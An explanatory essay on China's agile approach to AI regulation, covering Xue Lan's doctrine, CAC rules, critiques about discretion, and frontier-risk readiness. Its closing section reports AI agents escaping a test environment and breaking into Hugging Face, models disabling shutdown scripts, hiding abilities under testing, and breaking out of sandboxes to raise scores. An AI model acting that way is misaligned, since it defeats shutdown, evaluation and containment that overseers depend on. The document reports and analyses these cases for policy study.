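# China's agile governance of AI: criticisms, defences and comparisons

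## What is agile governance, and how does China apply it to AI?

Agile governance is a way of regulating fast-changing technology. Officials work with the companies they regulate to make quick, targeted rules that they expect to revise. The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, published a definition in 2018. The idea's leading advocate in China is Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and official Chinese documents on AI have used the phrase since 2019. China has no general AI law and regulates AI through narrower instruments. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and data, has led most of the binding ones.

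### The pacing problem

The case for agile governance starts from the pacing problem, which is that technologies change faster than governments make rules for them. In *Agile Governance*, a 2026 interview with Xue, the podcaster Kaiser Kuo gave the car as an early example, since people were driving before anyone had invented speed limits, driving licences or traffic lights. The OECD's *Why innovation needs smarter governance not just faster tech* (2025) describes the same problem for AI, quantum technology and autonomous systems.

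Xue told Kuo that AI is still a special case because of its speed and reach. New frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) used to appear about every six months and now sometimes appear within weeks of each other. Biotechnology matters in certain sectors, but Xue could think of no area that AI would leave unaffected. This reach creates a problem of organisation as well as timing for government, because no single ministry is responsible for everything AI affects. Most of China's AI rules are issued jointly by several agencies.

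The World Economic Forum's *Agile Governance* (2018) defined the approach as "adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable policymaking", and added that governments now share policymaking with other groups. This definition is too general to tell a regulator how finished a rule must be before it is issued. In January 2026, the World Economic Forum (2026) argued more specifically that the most serious operational risks of AI appear some time after a system goes into use, as it adapts or interacts with other models, so periodic compliance checks will tend to miss them.

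### Xue Lan's version

Xue trained in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, and is dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua. Xue is also dean of the university's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), as Tsinghua University's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章* (2024) confirms, and chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, which China's science ministry set up in 2019. CGTN's *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (2019) called the committee "the AI branch of the Chinese government", but this overstates its role. The committee gives expert advice, while companies answer to the CAC and the ministries.

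The Forum's paper used the term before Xue did. The idea did not begin with AI alone, as a 2019 Chinese article by Xue and Zhao Jing discussed agile governance of emerging industries in general. In the interview with Kuo, Xue conceded that "agile" and "governance" make an odd pair, because governance suggests something official and slow. Xue said the aim is to keep the function of governance but change how officials carry it out, borrowing from industry. This is meant to distinguish agile governance from deregulation.

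Xue's version has three elements. The first is a change of mindset about what makes a good rule. In Xue's description, regulators normally study the problem thoroughly, review all the evidence, close every gap, consult experts and stakeholders on a draft, and then issue a comprehensive and accurate regulation. By the time they finish, the AI they are regulating has changed. Xue therefore tells regulators, "You can't be comprehensive. You can't be accurate on everything," and advises them to issue an incomplete rule while it is still useful. The argument assumes that correcting an early, rough rule does less harm than waiting for a good one. This seems plausible for a labelling requirement, but it is less obviously true where companies have to build a product around the rule, or where a gap in it allows irreversible harm.

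Xue also said that regulators and firms should stop playing cat and mouse and work as partners. One practical reason is that a developer usually knows what its system can do before any official does. Tsinghua University's I-AIIG has itself worked this way. It wrote a consultation draft on global AI governance and China's approach to it, *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, with Alibaba, one of the country's largest AI developers. The example also shows why partnership is uncomfortable, because an institute whose dean advises the state on AI governance was drafting policy ideas with a company that has a large stake in the outcome.

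The last element is a preference for what Kuo's outline of the interview calls "light-touch tools". These would include guidelines, voluntary standards and warnings before fines, but not licences or bans. Light tools suit incomplete rules because a mistake in a guideline is easier to undo than one in a licensing system.

### The phrase in official texts

Chinese official documents use the phrase more loosely than Xue does. On 17 June 2019 the expert committee, which Xue already headed according to Technology Times, issued eight principles for AI, the last of which was agile governance. In the translation in DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019), this principle covers respecting the "natural laws of AI development", finding and resolving risks, improving management over the whole life of a product, and studying the dangers of more advanced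 AI in future. It does not mention incomplete rules, and cooperation with companies falls under a separate principle.

Four years later, China began using the phrase in its diplomacy. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) is a set of proposals to other countries from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. One proposal is to "implement agile governance", test systems according to their level of risk, and treat different tiers and categories of system differently. The proposal's stated purpose is a "rapid and effective response". Speed is now part of the meaning, though here it comes from sorting systems by risk, which Xue's definition does not require.

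The closest match to Xue's idea is in the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), which TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, wrote to put the 2023 initiative into effect. Under the heading of agile governance, the committee promised to track how AI develops, propose measures tailored to particular risks and keep "swiftly adjusting our governance measures as needed". It has at least revised the framework. According to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the government issued version 3.0 in September 2026, two years after the first.

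None of these three texts is binding, so a company cannot violate the principle of agile governance, and officials do not have to show that their decisions comply with it.

### The instruments

A different set of documents sets out what companies actually have to do. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) notes that observers often call the country's approach "vertical", meaning that the government writes separate rules for different uses of AI, whereas the European Union passed one "horizontal" act to cover them all. These are the main instruments.

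| Instrument | Issuer | Subject | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms | CAC and three other agencies | Algorithms that select, rank or push online content | In force 1 March 2022 | Binding agency rule |
| Provisions on deep synthesis | CAC and two ministries | Synthetic text, images, audio and video, including deepfakes | In force 10 January 2023 | Binding agency rule |
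| Interim Measures | CAC and six other agencies | Generative AI services offered to the public | In force 15 August 2023 | Binding agency rule |
| Labelling measures | CAC and three other agencies | Marks on AI-generated content | In force 1 September 2025 | Binding agency measures, with a national standard |
| Revised Cybersecurity Law | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | Network security, now with a provision on AI | In force 1 January 2026 | National law |
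| Opinions on AI agents | CAC, state planning commission and industry ministry | Systems that act for a user | Issued 8 May 2026 | Policy guidance |

The last column explains much of the speed. In China, the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws, the State Council (the cabinet) issues administrative regulations, and ministries and agencies issue rules below those. An agency can write or amend its own rules without a vote in the legislature. But agency rules have weak penalties of their own, so the Interim Measures refer to the penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Because the quick rules depend on laws that take longer to pass, the arrangement would work less well in a country without broad laws on data and networks.

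The instruments also overlap. A company that offers the public a tool for making videos must comply with the deep synthesis provisions, the Interim Measures and the labelling measures. The labelling measures are the most concrete of the instruments. As the China Economic Net reporter 富 (2026) explained in *Can China's AI governance experience travel?*, AI-generated text, images, audio and video must carry a visible notice, and the file must contain machine-readable data that lets a platform recognise the content after someone has copied it. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026), an overview for foreign businesses, gives labelling and new rules for particular sectors as the two main reasons enforcement intensified in 2026.

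The opinions on AI agents are the newest instrument in the table and the closest to a light tool. They define an agent as a system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and carry out tasks autonomously. They divide decisions into those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. The user keeps the right to know what the agent is doing and has the final say. Pravin Kaushal writes in The Wire that agents in high-risk sectors such as healthcare and finance face filing, testing and recall requirements, while office and consumer agents get lighter oversight from platforms.

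Kaushal also mistakenly calls the document a "statutory framework". The official report, Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), describes it as a set of implementation guidelines. Much of it is industrial policy, and it lists 19 uses that the government wants to encourage. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official named privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over agents' behaviour as the risks, but presented the opinions as a way of carrying out the "AI+" policy of August 2025. Under that policy, adoption of new smart devices, agents and similar applications is to exceed 70 per cent by 2027. In *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a digest of reporting on the document,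 Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, described the legal strategy as using "small-incision" laws to deal with typical risks one at a time while products are changing quickly, then consolidating what the problems have in common in later legislation.

### A general AI law

That consolidation has not happened yet. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that China still had no dedicated national AI law in early November 2026. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning commission, promised faster work on a "foundational and comprehensive" AI law and on further laws covering data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. The justice minister, He Rong, had said in the spring that research on AI legislation would speed up in 2026. Both statements suggest that a bill is still being prepared. The Standing Committee closed its next session on 6 November. Xinhua's *China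 passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists laws on public-interest litigation and Antarctica among the measures it adopted, but none on AI. By early December there was no public sign that a draft of a general AI law had reached the legislature.

Meanwhile, AI provisions are entering Chinese law by other routes. Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that draft revisions to the Road Traffic Safety Law, which went to lawmakers in August, include a chapter on autonomous vehicles. Local legislatures are also writing AI regulations, and the state newsweekly 瞭望's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) treats these as preparing the way for national rules on AI safety. Chinese policymakers were trying rules in one place before adopting them everywhere long before there was any talk of agile governance.

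### Doctrine and practice

China's regulation of AI fits the doctrine of agile governance only in part. The rules are narrow and the agencies have made them quickly, as the doctrine recommends. But the doctrine also favours light tools, and public AI services able to shape opinion must complete a compulsory security assessment and filing with the CAC. The Interim Measures describe their own method as "inclusive and prudent" supervision by category and tier, not as "agile governance". Xue has also distinguished China's rules from agile governance at least once. In a speech published as Xue (2026) in *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, Xue listed the revised Cybersecurity Law and the rules on deep synthesis and generative AI as China's practice, then mentioned agile governance as something the international community is exploring. This passing remark is weak evidence, but one would not expect it if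 the rules had simply put the doctrine into effect.

The abstract of *人工智能敏捷治理实践*, a Chinese paper on putting agile governance of AI into practice, says that agility has become the consensus but regulators have little guidance on how to achieve it. It also argues that agencies that work through a bureaucratic hierarchy are naturally bad at handling uncertainty. The paper proposes classifying AI industries by their characteristics and matching a set of policy tools to each class. *A point–line–plane analysis of China's agile approach to AI governance* (Zhu, 2026) starts from existing practice instead. It maps who takes part in Chinese AI policymaking and how they interact, then describes the system as a whole.

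Xue's three elements concern method and leave open what the rules are for. A government could use quick, revisable rules to protect consumers, to promote an industry or to control what people read, and the CAC was regulating online content long before generative AI existed. If critics complain that the CAC uses its filing system to censor chatbots, a defender of agile governance can reasonably answer that the doctrine does not call for censorship. The defender cannot give the same answer to critics who complain that deliberately incomplete rules leave companies guessing what officials will demand, because incompleteness is part of the doctrine, and Xue puts it first.

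## Does it make rules that learn, or power that firms cannot predict?

The usual defence of incomplete rules is that regulators can fill the gaps later, when they know more. Zhang Linghan (2026) argues in *Progressive AI regulation* that China has worked this way since 2022. Zhang directs an institute of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law and sits on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. According to Zhang, each rule answered a problem that people could already see. The rule on recommendation algorithms made platforms file their algorithms with the state. The deep synthesis rule added duties for suppliers and users of the technology and required labels on synthetic content. The labelling measures of 2025 set out the details of those labels. A 2026 rule requires providers of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to a machine, and to give extra protection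 to minors and old people, who may come to depend on the chatbots emotionally.

Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) is an interview with Yao Xu of the university's centre for AI governance, who calls the same method "moving fast in small steps". Yao adds that regulation can help innovation, because a company that knows the limits can plan around them. This fits the labelling measures, since a company can check whether its files carry the required data. It fits less well where a rule is vague, or where officials change how they apply it for reasons a company cannot see.

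The best evidence that the rules build on each other is the algorithm registry, which the 2022 rule created. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, compares it to scaffolding that makes each later rule easier to construct. Developers whose algorithms could shape public opinion must report how they trained and deployed them, including which datasets they used, and must assess the algorithms' security. The CAC used the registry again for deep synthesis and generative AI. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, add that officials learned from these early rules which information was useful and which demands were technically feasible. So the CAC learned mostly how to administer rules, which doesn't show whether the rules reduce the harms they target.

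Liu Ruoxuan and Fan Bo (2023), in *行政检查、行政约谈能提升平台规制的效果吗*, measured the results of regulation, though for ride-hailing platforms and not for AI. They used the sentiment of posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network, to gauge how well regulation was working before and after two kinds of intervention: inspections, which carry a threat of punishment, and regulatory talks, in which officials try to persuade a company to change. Both helped at first, but neither had a lasting effect. The effect of inspections was more robust. Although public sentiment is a rough measure of safety, the result fits poorly with agile governance's preference for light tools.

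### How the Interim Measures took shape

The CAC finished its deep synthesis rule on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rule technically covered most generative AI, but by 11 April 2023 the CAC had published a new draft rule. The draft required providers to ensure that their training data and their systems' output were true and accurate. No provider could guarantee this, because language models sometimes get facts wrong. Singer and Sheehan call the standard "effectively impossible".

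Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes. Baidu, which had released an invitation-only version of its chatbot Ernie Bot a month before the draft, quietly lobbied for similar changes. The final text, issued in July, adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. The law professor Angela Zhang compares the two versions in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). These are the main changes she describes.

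| Matter | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of data and output | Provider must ensure it | Provider must take appropriate measures |
| Illegal output | Provider must adjust the model within three months | No three-month deadline |
| Profiling of users | Banned | No ban |
| Response to users' violations | Provider must suspend or end the service | Provider may warn the user or limit functions |
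| What counts as a violation | Includes breaches of commercial and social ethics | Illegal activity only |

The July text also does not cover tools for business customers, or research that never reaches the public. TC260 then wrote detailed technical requirements. Singer and Sheehan call these still highly burdensome, but say the requirements gave developers a clearer path to compliance.

The CAC corrected a bad draft in three months, which deserves some credit. But it cannot have learned from the draft's results, because the draft never took effect. It learned instead from researchers and companies, who explained the problems before it issued the rule. The CAC was unusually fast, but any government that publishes drafts for comment can learn this way, and Xue's description of conventional regulation includes such a stage.

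Bargaining inside the government also mattered. The CAC issued the April draft alone, but seven agencies signed the July text, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, signed second. Singer and Sheehan explain that the order of signatures reflects influence. Angela Zhang reads the final text as a compromise that favoured officials who wanted AI to develop. The title of an article Zhang Linghan wrote at the time reflected the new priority, calling failure to develop the greatest threat to security. The economy was weak and youth unemployment had reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023, so the leadership had reason to want a softer rule that summer regardless of what anyone had learned about chatbots.

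If regulators revised the Interim Measures based on how they had worked, that would be a clearer case of learning. Nearly three years after the measures appeared, Yao still said it was "worth discussing" whether the filing method needed reform.

### Vague duties and weak checks

Some of the regulators' discretion comes from vague wording. The rule on recommendation algorithms tells platforms to "actively transmit positive energy", an official phrase for uplifting content. The deep synthesis rule requires content to "adhere to the correct political direction". Singer and Sheehan judge many of these provisions too vague to enforce. Officials can still cite them as a reason to act against a company, because no company can show that it has transmitted enough positive energy. More concrete duties have had visible effects, such as platforms adding settings that let users turn off algorithmic recommendations.

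In many countries, a company could ask a court to narrow a vague duty. Angela Zhang's earlier article on internet platforms, *Agility Over Stability* (2022), finds that Chinese companies may challenge regulators in court but seldom do. In 2021, Alibaba thanked the authorities after they imposed a record fine of almost $2.8 billion. In the United States that June, a federal judge dismissed two antitrust cases against Facebook. The Communist Party closely supervises Chinese judges and expects them to follow central policy, so the meaning of the same wording can change as leaders' priorities shift between growth and control.

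Singer and Sheehan trace such changes through four eras. From 2017 to early 2020, the government thought China was catching up in AI and regulated it lightly. From 2020 to late 2022, when Chinese companies dominated facial recognition and the economy was recovering, it tightened control. ChatGPT then showed that China had fallen behind, and officials loosened the rules. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model comparable to the best American ones, and China's leaders regained their confidence. Some signs of tighter control followed. Officials in Zhejiang province reportedly began screening DeepSeek's potential investors, and some of its staff reportedly handed in their passports.

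If this pattern is real, officials revise rules according to how strong they think China is, and evidence about risk matters less. But the pattern rests on only four periods. Until 2025 technological confidence and economic growth also rose and fell together, so nobody could tell which of them moved policy. Since then AI companies have been strong while the economy has been weak, and the evidence is mixed. In Sinica Podcast's *The Platform State*, a 2026 interview with Angela Zhang and the management scholar Alex Yang, Kuo mentioned that the sale of the AI company Manus to Meta had to be undone and that leading researchers face exit bans. But the opinions on AI agents from the same year promote the industry at least as much as they restrain it. Control seems to have tightened more over people and ownership than over what companies may build.

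### The crackdown of 2020–22

Companies also remember how quickly regulation tightened in 2020. On 2 November, four financial regulators published draft rules that would require online lenders to fund at least 30 per cent of loans they made jointly with banks. The next day, the authorities suspended what would have been the world's largest share offering, by Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group. Draft antitrust guidelines for platforms appeared about a week later. In 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba and the delivery company Meituan a combined $3.3 billion, and the CAC opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi two days after it listed in New York. The government also forced tutoring companies to become non-profit.

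These cases concerned finance, competition and data, so they are not direct evidence about the AI rules, but they are still relevant because the CAC and the market regulator also write them. In the outline of the interview with Xue, Kuo asked whether the crackdown was a "failure of the model, or agility of a different kind".

In a 2022 article, Angela Zhang explains the swings in Chinese policy with a model whose five parts spell HAPPY: hierarchy, adaptability, parochialism, pliancy and yelp. Power is concentrated in top leaders, who adapt quickly but lack detailed information. Regulators are parochial, each guarding its own territory. Companies are pliant, obeying orders while lobbying for better terms. Censorship leaves ordinary users with few ways to complain, so they must "yelp" to be heard.

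While the leaders want growth, regulators avoid anything that might threaten it, and companies encourage them to hold back. Little bad news reaches the leaders, so problems get worse until there is a crisis and the leaders order a campaign. Every agency then has a reason to show zeal, and courts are unlikely to restrain it. Ant, for example, had long presented itself as a technology company rather than a financial institution, which helped it avoid financial regulation. The crisis came when Jack Ma, its founder, attacked that regulation in a speech in Shanghai in October 2020.

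In this model, the long delay and the sudden crackdown have the same cause. Regulators who followed Xue's advice would have made small corrections while the problems were still small. The crackdown is therefore weak evidence against quick, modest rules, and better evidence that a preference for light tools does not bind the leadership once it decides to intervene.

The campaign's economic cost is hard to measure. Angela Zhang's 2024 article puts the loss in technology companies' market value at more than $1 trillion. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, reported in 2021 that the investment group SoftBank would hold off investing in China until the extent of the crackdown became clear. ICTworks, a website on technology and development, cites estimates of more than 200,000 job losses at internet companies between mid-2021 and spring 2022. However, a contributor to a 2023 DigiChina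 forum rejected the word "crackdown", noting that the campaign hardly touched robotics, semiconductors or biotechnology and that venture investment in Chinese technology reached a record in 2021. These accounts may be compatible if investors moved money from consumer platforms to sectors the state favoured.

Angela Zhang became more critical of the campaign. In 2022 she credited it with giving merchants, drivers and other platform users more bargaining power. By 2024, in The Strategist's interview *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, she saw few if any benefits and thought it had entrenched the dominant companies.

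In April 2022 the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership body, called for an end to the campaign and a move to "normalised" regulation, according to Liu Hang and Wu Hemao's article on what that phrase should mean. But the targets kept changing. *Growing Challenges of Internet Platforms Spur Calls for Reform* (Guan, Sun and Bao, 2025) reported a new round of action in January 2025 aimed at platforms' own rules and algorithms, whereas the earlier round had dealt with their expansion and competition.

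Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 from a year earlier, even though DeepSeek had just impressed the world. Singer and Sheehan attribute investors' caution to slow growth and geopolitics as well as regulatory scrutiny, so uncertain rules explain at most part of the fall. The direct burden of compliance is easier to see. Lawyers cited by Angela Zhang said the security assessment for generative AI was stricter than earlier assessments of online services and required detailed information and considerable time.

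### Signals, filings and bargains

Angela Zhang's 2024 article also offers the best reply to the complaint about uncertainty. She argues that the Interim Measures work largely as a signal. Because policy often outranks law in China, investors study a new rule to find out what the leaders want, and they learned from the cuts between April and July that the leaders wanted AI to grow. Investors had interpreted an earlier omission in the same way. For two decades, Chinese internet companies had raised foreign capital through offshore holding companies, a structure that the government neither allowed nor banned. A 2015 draft law proposed stricter controls on the structure, but the final 2019 law left them out, and many investors took this as a sign that the government would tolerate it.

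Officials' use of discretion is therefore more predictable than the wording of the rules suggests, at least for people who follow Chinese politics closely. But the signal is reliable only while the policy behind it stays in place. Angela Zhang herself says that interim rules are a weak commitment, particularly in the long term.

The filing numbers support her view that the system lets products through. Singer and Sheehan count 64 generative AI services filed with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Yao put the total at nearly 800 models in May 2026. If "services" and "models" are the same unit, companies completed about 500 more filings in about sixteen months, a faster pace than in 2024. But counts of successful filings leave out companies that gave up and do not show how long the others waited. Singer and Sheehan take the increase as a sign that the CAC has become confident in its control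 of content. The CAC's specialist teams have audited how reliably chatbots give acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions.

Other scholars dispute that the state simply commands and companies obey. Chen and Xu's *State, Society, and Market* (2025) studied the protection of minors and content regulation, and found that companies and social groups help make the rules. Cheng and Lim's *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (2025) examined company constitutions, procurement contracts and policy documents. It found that the state typically holds only a minority stake in AI companies, that local governments steer them more with money than with orders, and that companies help shape the rules.

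As a small example of this influence, Sheehan says the technology company Tencent popularised the term "deep synthesis" to replace "deepfakes", which sounded worse, and regulators adopted it. Journalists and academics have also had some success. They documented how algorithms put food delivery workers in danger, and the rule on recommendation algorithms then included protections for workers.

Firms and officials clearly do negotiate, but this does not answer the criticism about discretion, because officials have something to trade only if they can choose how strictly to apply a rule. Cheng and Lim list "selective oversight" among the tools of local government. The evidence is also limited. Chen and Xu leave politically sensitive areas for separate study, and Cheng and Lim accept that public information does not capture every channel of state influence. Baidu and Tencent could make themselves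 heard, but a small start-up may just have to comply. Zhu identifies six groups in Chinese AI policymaking whose interests sometimes conflict, and concludes that trust between them will determine whether the agile approach is sustainable. That trust is harder to build when regulators can change the terms and companies have little chance of winning in court.

### Political content and other harms

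Angela Zhang calls China's approach "bifurcated" because it combines strict control of information with industry-friendly rules on other matters. Unwelcome political content threatens the Party's control of public debate, and policing such content is the CAC's main job. Discrimination, job losses and privacy breaches have not yet become serious threats to political stability. Strict rules on these harms could also slow an industry in which the state is an investor, a supplier of data and a customer.

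The Interim Measures treat content and copyright very differently. The security assessment lets officials check a chatbot's content before its launch. The Measures also forbid providers to infringe intellectual property when they process training data, but leave the definition of infringement to later laws or to the courts, which are sensitive to policy.

Even the control of content has loosened slightly. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials may have come to see chatbots as less dangerous than social media, because a chatbot's forbidden remark about Tiananmen reaches one person, while a post can spread to millions.

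The charge of laxity dates from 2024 and is partly out of date. In the 2026 interview, Angela Zhang and Yang still described generative AI regulation as light, but they treated physical AI, such as robots and self-driving taxis, as a very different case. The rule on companion chatbots also deals with a harm that has little to do with politics. It would give the CAC a good opportunity to learn from results, since the agency could find out how many minors still become dependent on these products and adjust providers' duties to match.

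## Can it deal with the risks of the most advanced AI systems?

Dependence on companion chatbots builds gradually, so the CAC can tighten its rule while most users are still unharmed. Frontier AI is harder to govern this way, because its worst harms might leave officials no chance to correct anything.

### The argument from irreversible harm

Governments have often regulated dangerous technology only after accidents. *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a report by the European think tank CFG, gives the example of American dams. The United States first introduced safety guidelines for federally owned dams in 1978, after several major failures, including that of the Teton Dam in 1976. These failures were visible and local, and engineers could apply the lessons to other dams. CFG argues that governments should set strict risk thresholds for advanced AI before an accident happens, since experts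 think people could lose control of it.

Officials would learn much less from past experience if an AI system's abilities increased suddenly. For example, a developer's current model might be unable to break into a well-defended network, but its next one might succeed. Tests of the current model would wrongly reassure officials, who might not discover the danger until an attack had already spread.

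Harm can also begin before there is a product. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A rule that applies only when a company launches a service would have come too late. In the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said the incident combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel concluded that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones, which may be better at hiding what they do.

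Open models are harder to withdraw than chatbot apps. In 2023, Chinese authorities ordered Apple to remove about a hundred chatbots from its Chinese app store, according to Angela Zhang. Officials cannot do this with a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone can keep a copy once a company publishes them. The standards committee TC260 acknowledges two weaknesses of open models in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026): users may remove their safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy.

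None of this shows that a disaster is likely. The UN panel does not predict a severe loss of control, though it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence of safety. The argument rests only on the weaker claim that some disasters would be too large or too permanent for a regulator to learn from. But officials who act before any harm has occurred must guess what they are guarding against. A bad guess would burden companies and give officials another vague power, which critics already dislike about China's rules.

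### What the binding rules miss

The Interim Measures do not cover business tools or unreleased research, so a modest public chatbot may need a security assessment while a far more capable model used only for a laboratory's own research does not. The Hugging Face agents would have been exempt if a Chinese company had been testing them.

China requires an assessment before launch. Angela Zhang described it as a licensing requirement and wrote in 2024 that no other country had one. But officials look mainly at content when they carry out the assessment. Zhang also warned that lenient regulation of other matters could let the rules fall behind the technology and lead to accidents or even disasters.

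Two years later, regulators' focus had changed little. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of reports on the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Alvin Graylin found that the authorities still concentrated on information security and political content. People close to the regulators told Graylin that this was what "safety" meant in practice. In the same collection, Paul Triolo was more hopeful and thought the conference showed Chinese thinking about loss of control starting to change. Their accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Triolo's evidence comes mostly from research institutes and Graylin's from regulators and companies. In June 2026, a contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* made a related complaint, that China's generative AI rules are thoughtful but mostly do not anticipate what the technology will do in the longer term.

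### Steps on frontier risk

Outside the binding rules, much more has happened since early 2025.

| Step | Date | Content | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety commitments by sixteen companies | Around early 2025 | Pledges similar to those that companies made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 | Nobody by law |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | February 2025 | A network of organisations that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes | Nobody |
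| Opinions on AI agents | May 2026 | Developers should be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents | Nobody directly, as policy guidance |
| State safety benchmark | In development, July 2026 | Tests of large models | Nobody yet |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Risk categories, countermeasures and guidelines, including for model development | Nobody directly, as guidance |
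| Monitoring, warning and emergency response | Restated as a goal, September 2026 | A system for noticing dangers and responding to them | Nobody yet |

The framework shows how far official thinking has moved. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that in the 2024 version, the drafters said they could not rule out that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. In the 2025 version, they added that its intelligence might leap suddenly, and made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles.

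Version 3.0 treats some of this behaviour as having already occurred. Citing industry reports, TC260 describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working and models that hid their abilities once they noticed they were being tested. It also describes models that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to get a better score. This last case closely resembles the Hugging Face incident. If that is what the drafters had in mind, they moved very quickly, turning a July accident into national guidance by 14 September. Version 3.0 also warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, at a speed people might not be able to foresee or control.

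However, the same document calls promoting innovation the "first priority", and companies do not have to follow it. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview with the state broadcaster, that regulators can still measure companies against the framework when supervising them, and that consumers may trust companies that follow it. A cautious company would therefore comply, but one racing to train a stronger model could decide not to, and officials would need some other rule to punish it.

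The plans for testing are also incomplete. In 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at the data and technology centre of the Party's cyberspace office, said in the same report that China urgently needed regular specialist testing of safety guardrails, and testing for poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components.

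### Who tests Chinese models?

The sixteen companies' commitments are voluntary, so a regulator cannot fine them for breaking one. Singer and Sheehan noted that many Chinese developers had been fairly free to set their own frontier safety policies, but thought these developers might now hesitate to depart from what the Party seemed to prefer. Such caution could strengthen or weaken the commitments, depending on how much the Party comes to care about them.

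Graylin found that the leading laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with government rules, which they already find burdensome. If so, what they test depends heavily on what the rules require, and the rules mostly concern content. Several people told Graylin that American limits on chip exports make the problem worse, because a laboratory short of computing power will test less thoroughly. These people have an obvious interest in saying so, but testing does compete with training for the same chips.

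Triolo thinks the Shanghai AI Laboratory may be China's most technically capable evaluator. Its OpenCompass platform runs models through hundreds of language and multimodal benchmarks, which makes successive models easier to compare. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, presented a method at the conference for testing a model's capabilities, safety, tool use and behaviour as an agent throughout its life cycle. In Beijing, Zeng Yi's institute has built ForesightSafety Bench, which covers autonomous agents and catastrophic risks, and I-AIIG works on international evaluation standards.

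None of these bodies is an independent inspector. The Shanghai laboratory develops its own models, so it would be judging competitors. Triolo also found little public evidence that the laboratory could demand access to a company's model before release, or that a bad result would automatically affect a regulator's decision. CnAISDA connects existing organisations and has no inspectorate of its own. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the state has begun building its own benchmark, but the stated concerns are data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Testing for these would not show whether a model is good at breaking into networks.

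In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, got past the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. This is one of the more worrying results on a Chinese model, but a single escape shows only that the model can do this, not how often it would or how well built the barrier was. Moonshot had already released Kimi K3 in July, just before the Shanghai conference. Outsiders can examine open models more easily, but if they do so only after release, a bad result comes too late to keep the weights private.

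### Xue on losing control

Xue emphasises loss of control more than the binding rules do. In a July 2026 interview with *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper (translated by the newsletter Pekingnology), Xue divided the risks of AI into misuse, loss of control and effects on society as a whole, and called loss of control "the most concerning". Xue said that misuse and loss of control had already begun to emerge, so it was essential to prepare in advance, and that past experience would not be enough to deal with new problems.

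Xue also said that people must keep ultimate control of AI systems, and that a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether to pause. When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, Xue did not say, and instead described an AI that keeps improving itself without human engineers, so that nobody could know how capable it would become. "That is a stage that must be avoided," Xue said.

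A doctrine of quick response cannot by itself keep AI out of a dangerous stage. Before any harm occurs, officials have to decide where that stage begins, find out how close each laboratory is and stop any that gets too near. Yet in the same interview Xue praised China for introducing laws quickly "when a problem emerges", which is the reactive method. Xue also said that rule-making must be "rigorous, cautious, and deliberate", although Xue had told Kuo that regulators should accept incomplete rules. Perhaps Xue was only explaining why governments are slow. If Xue meant it as advice, it fits the risk of losing control better than the usual doctrine does.

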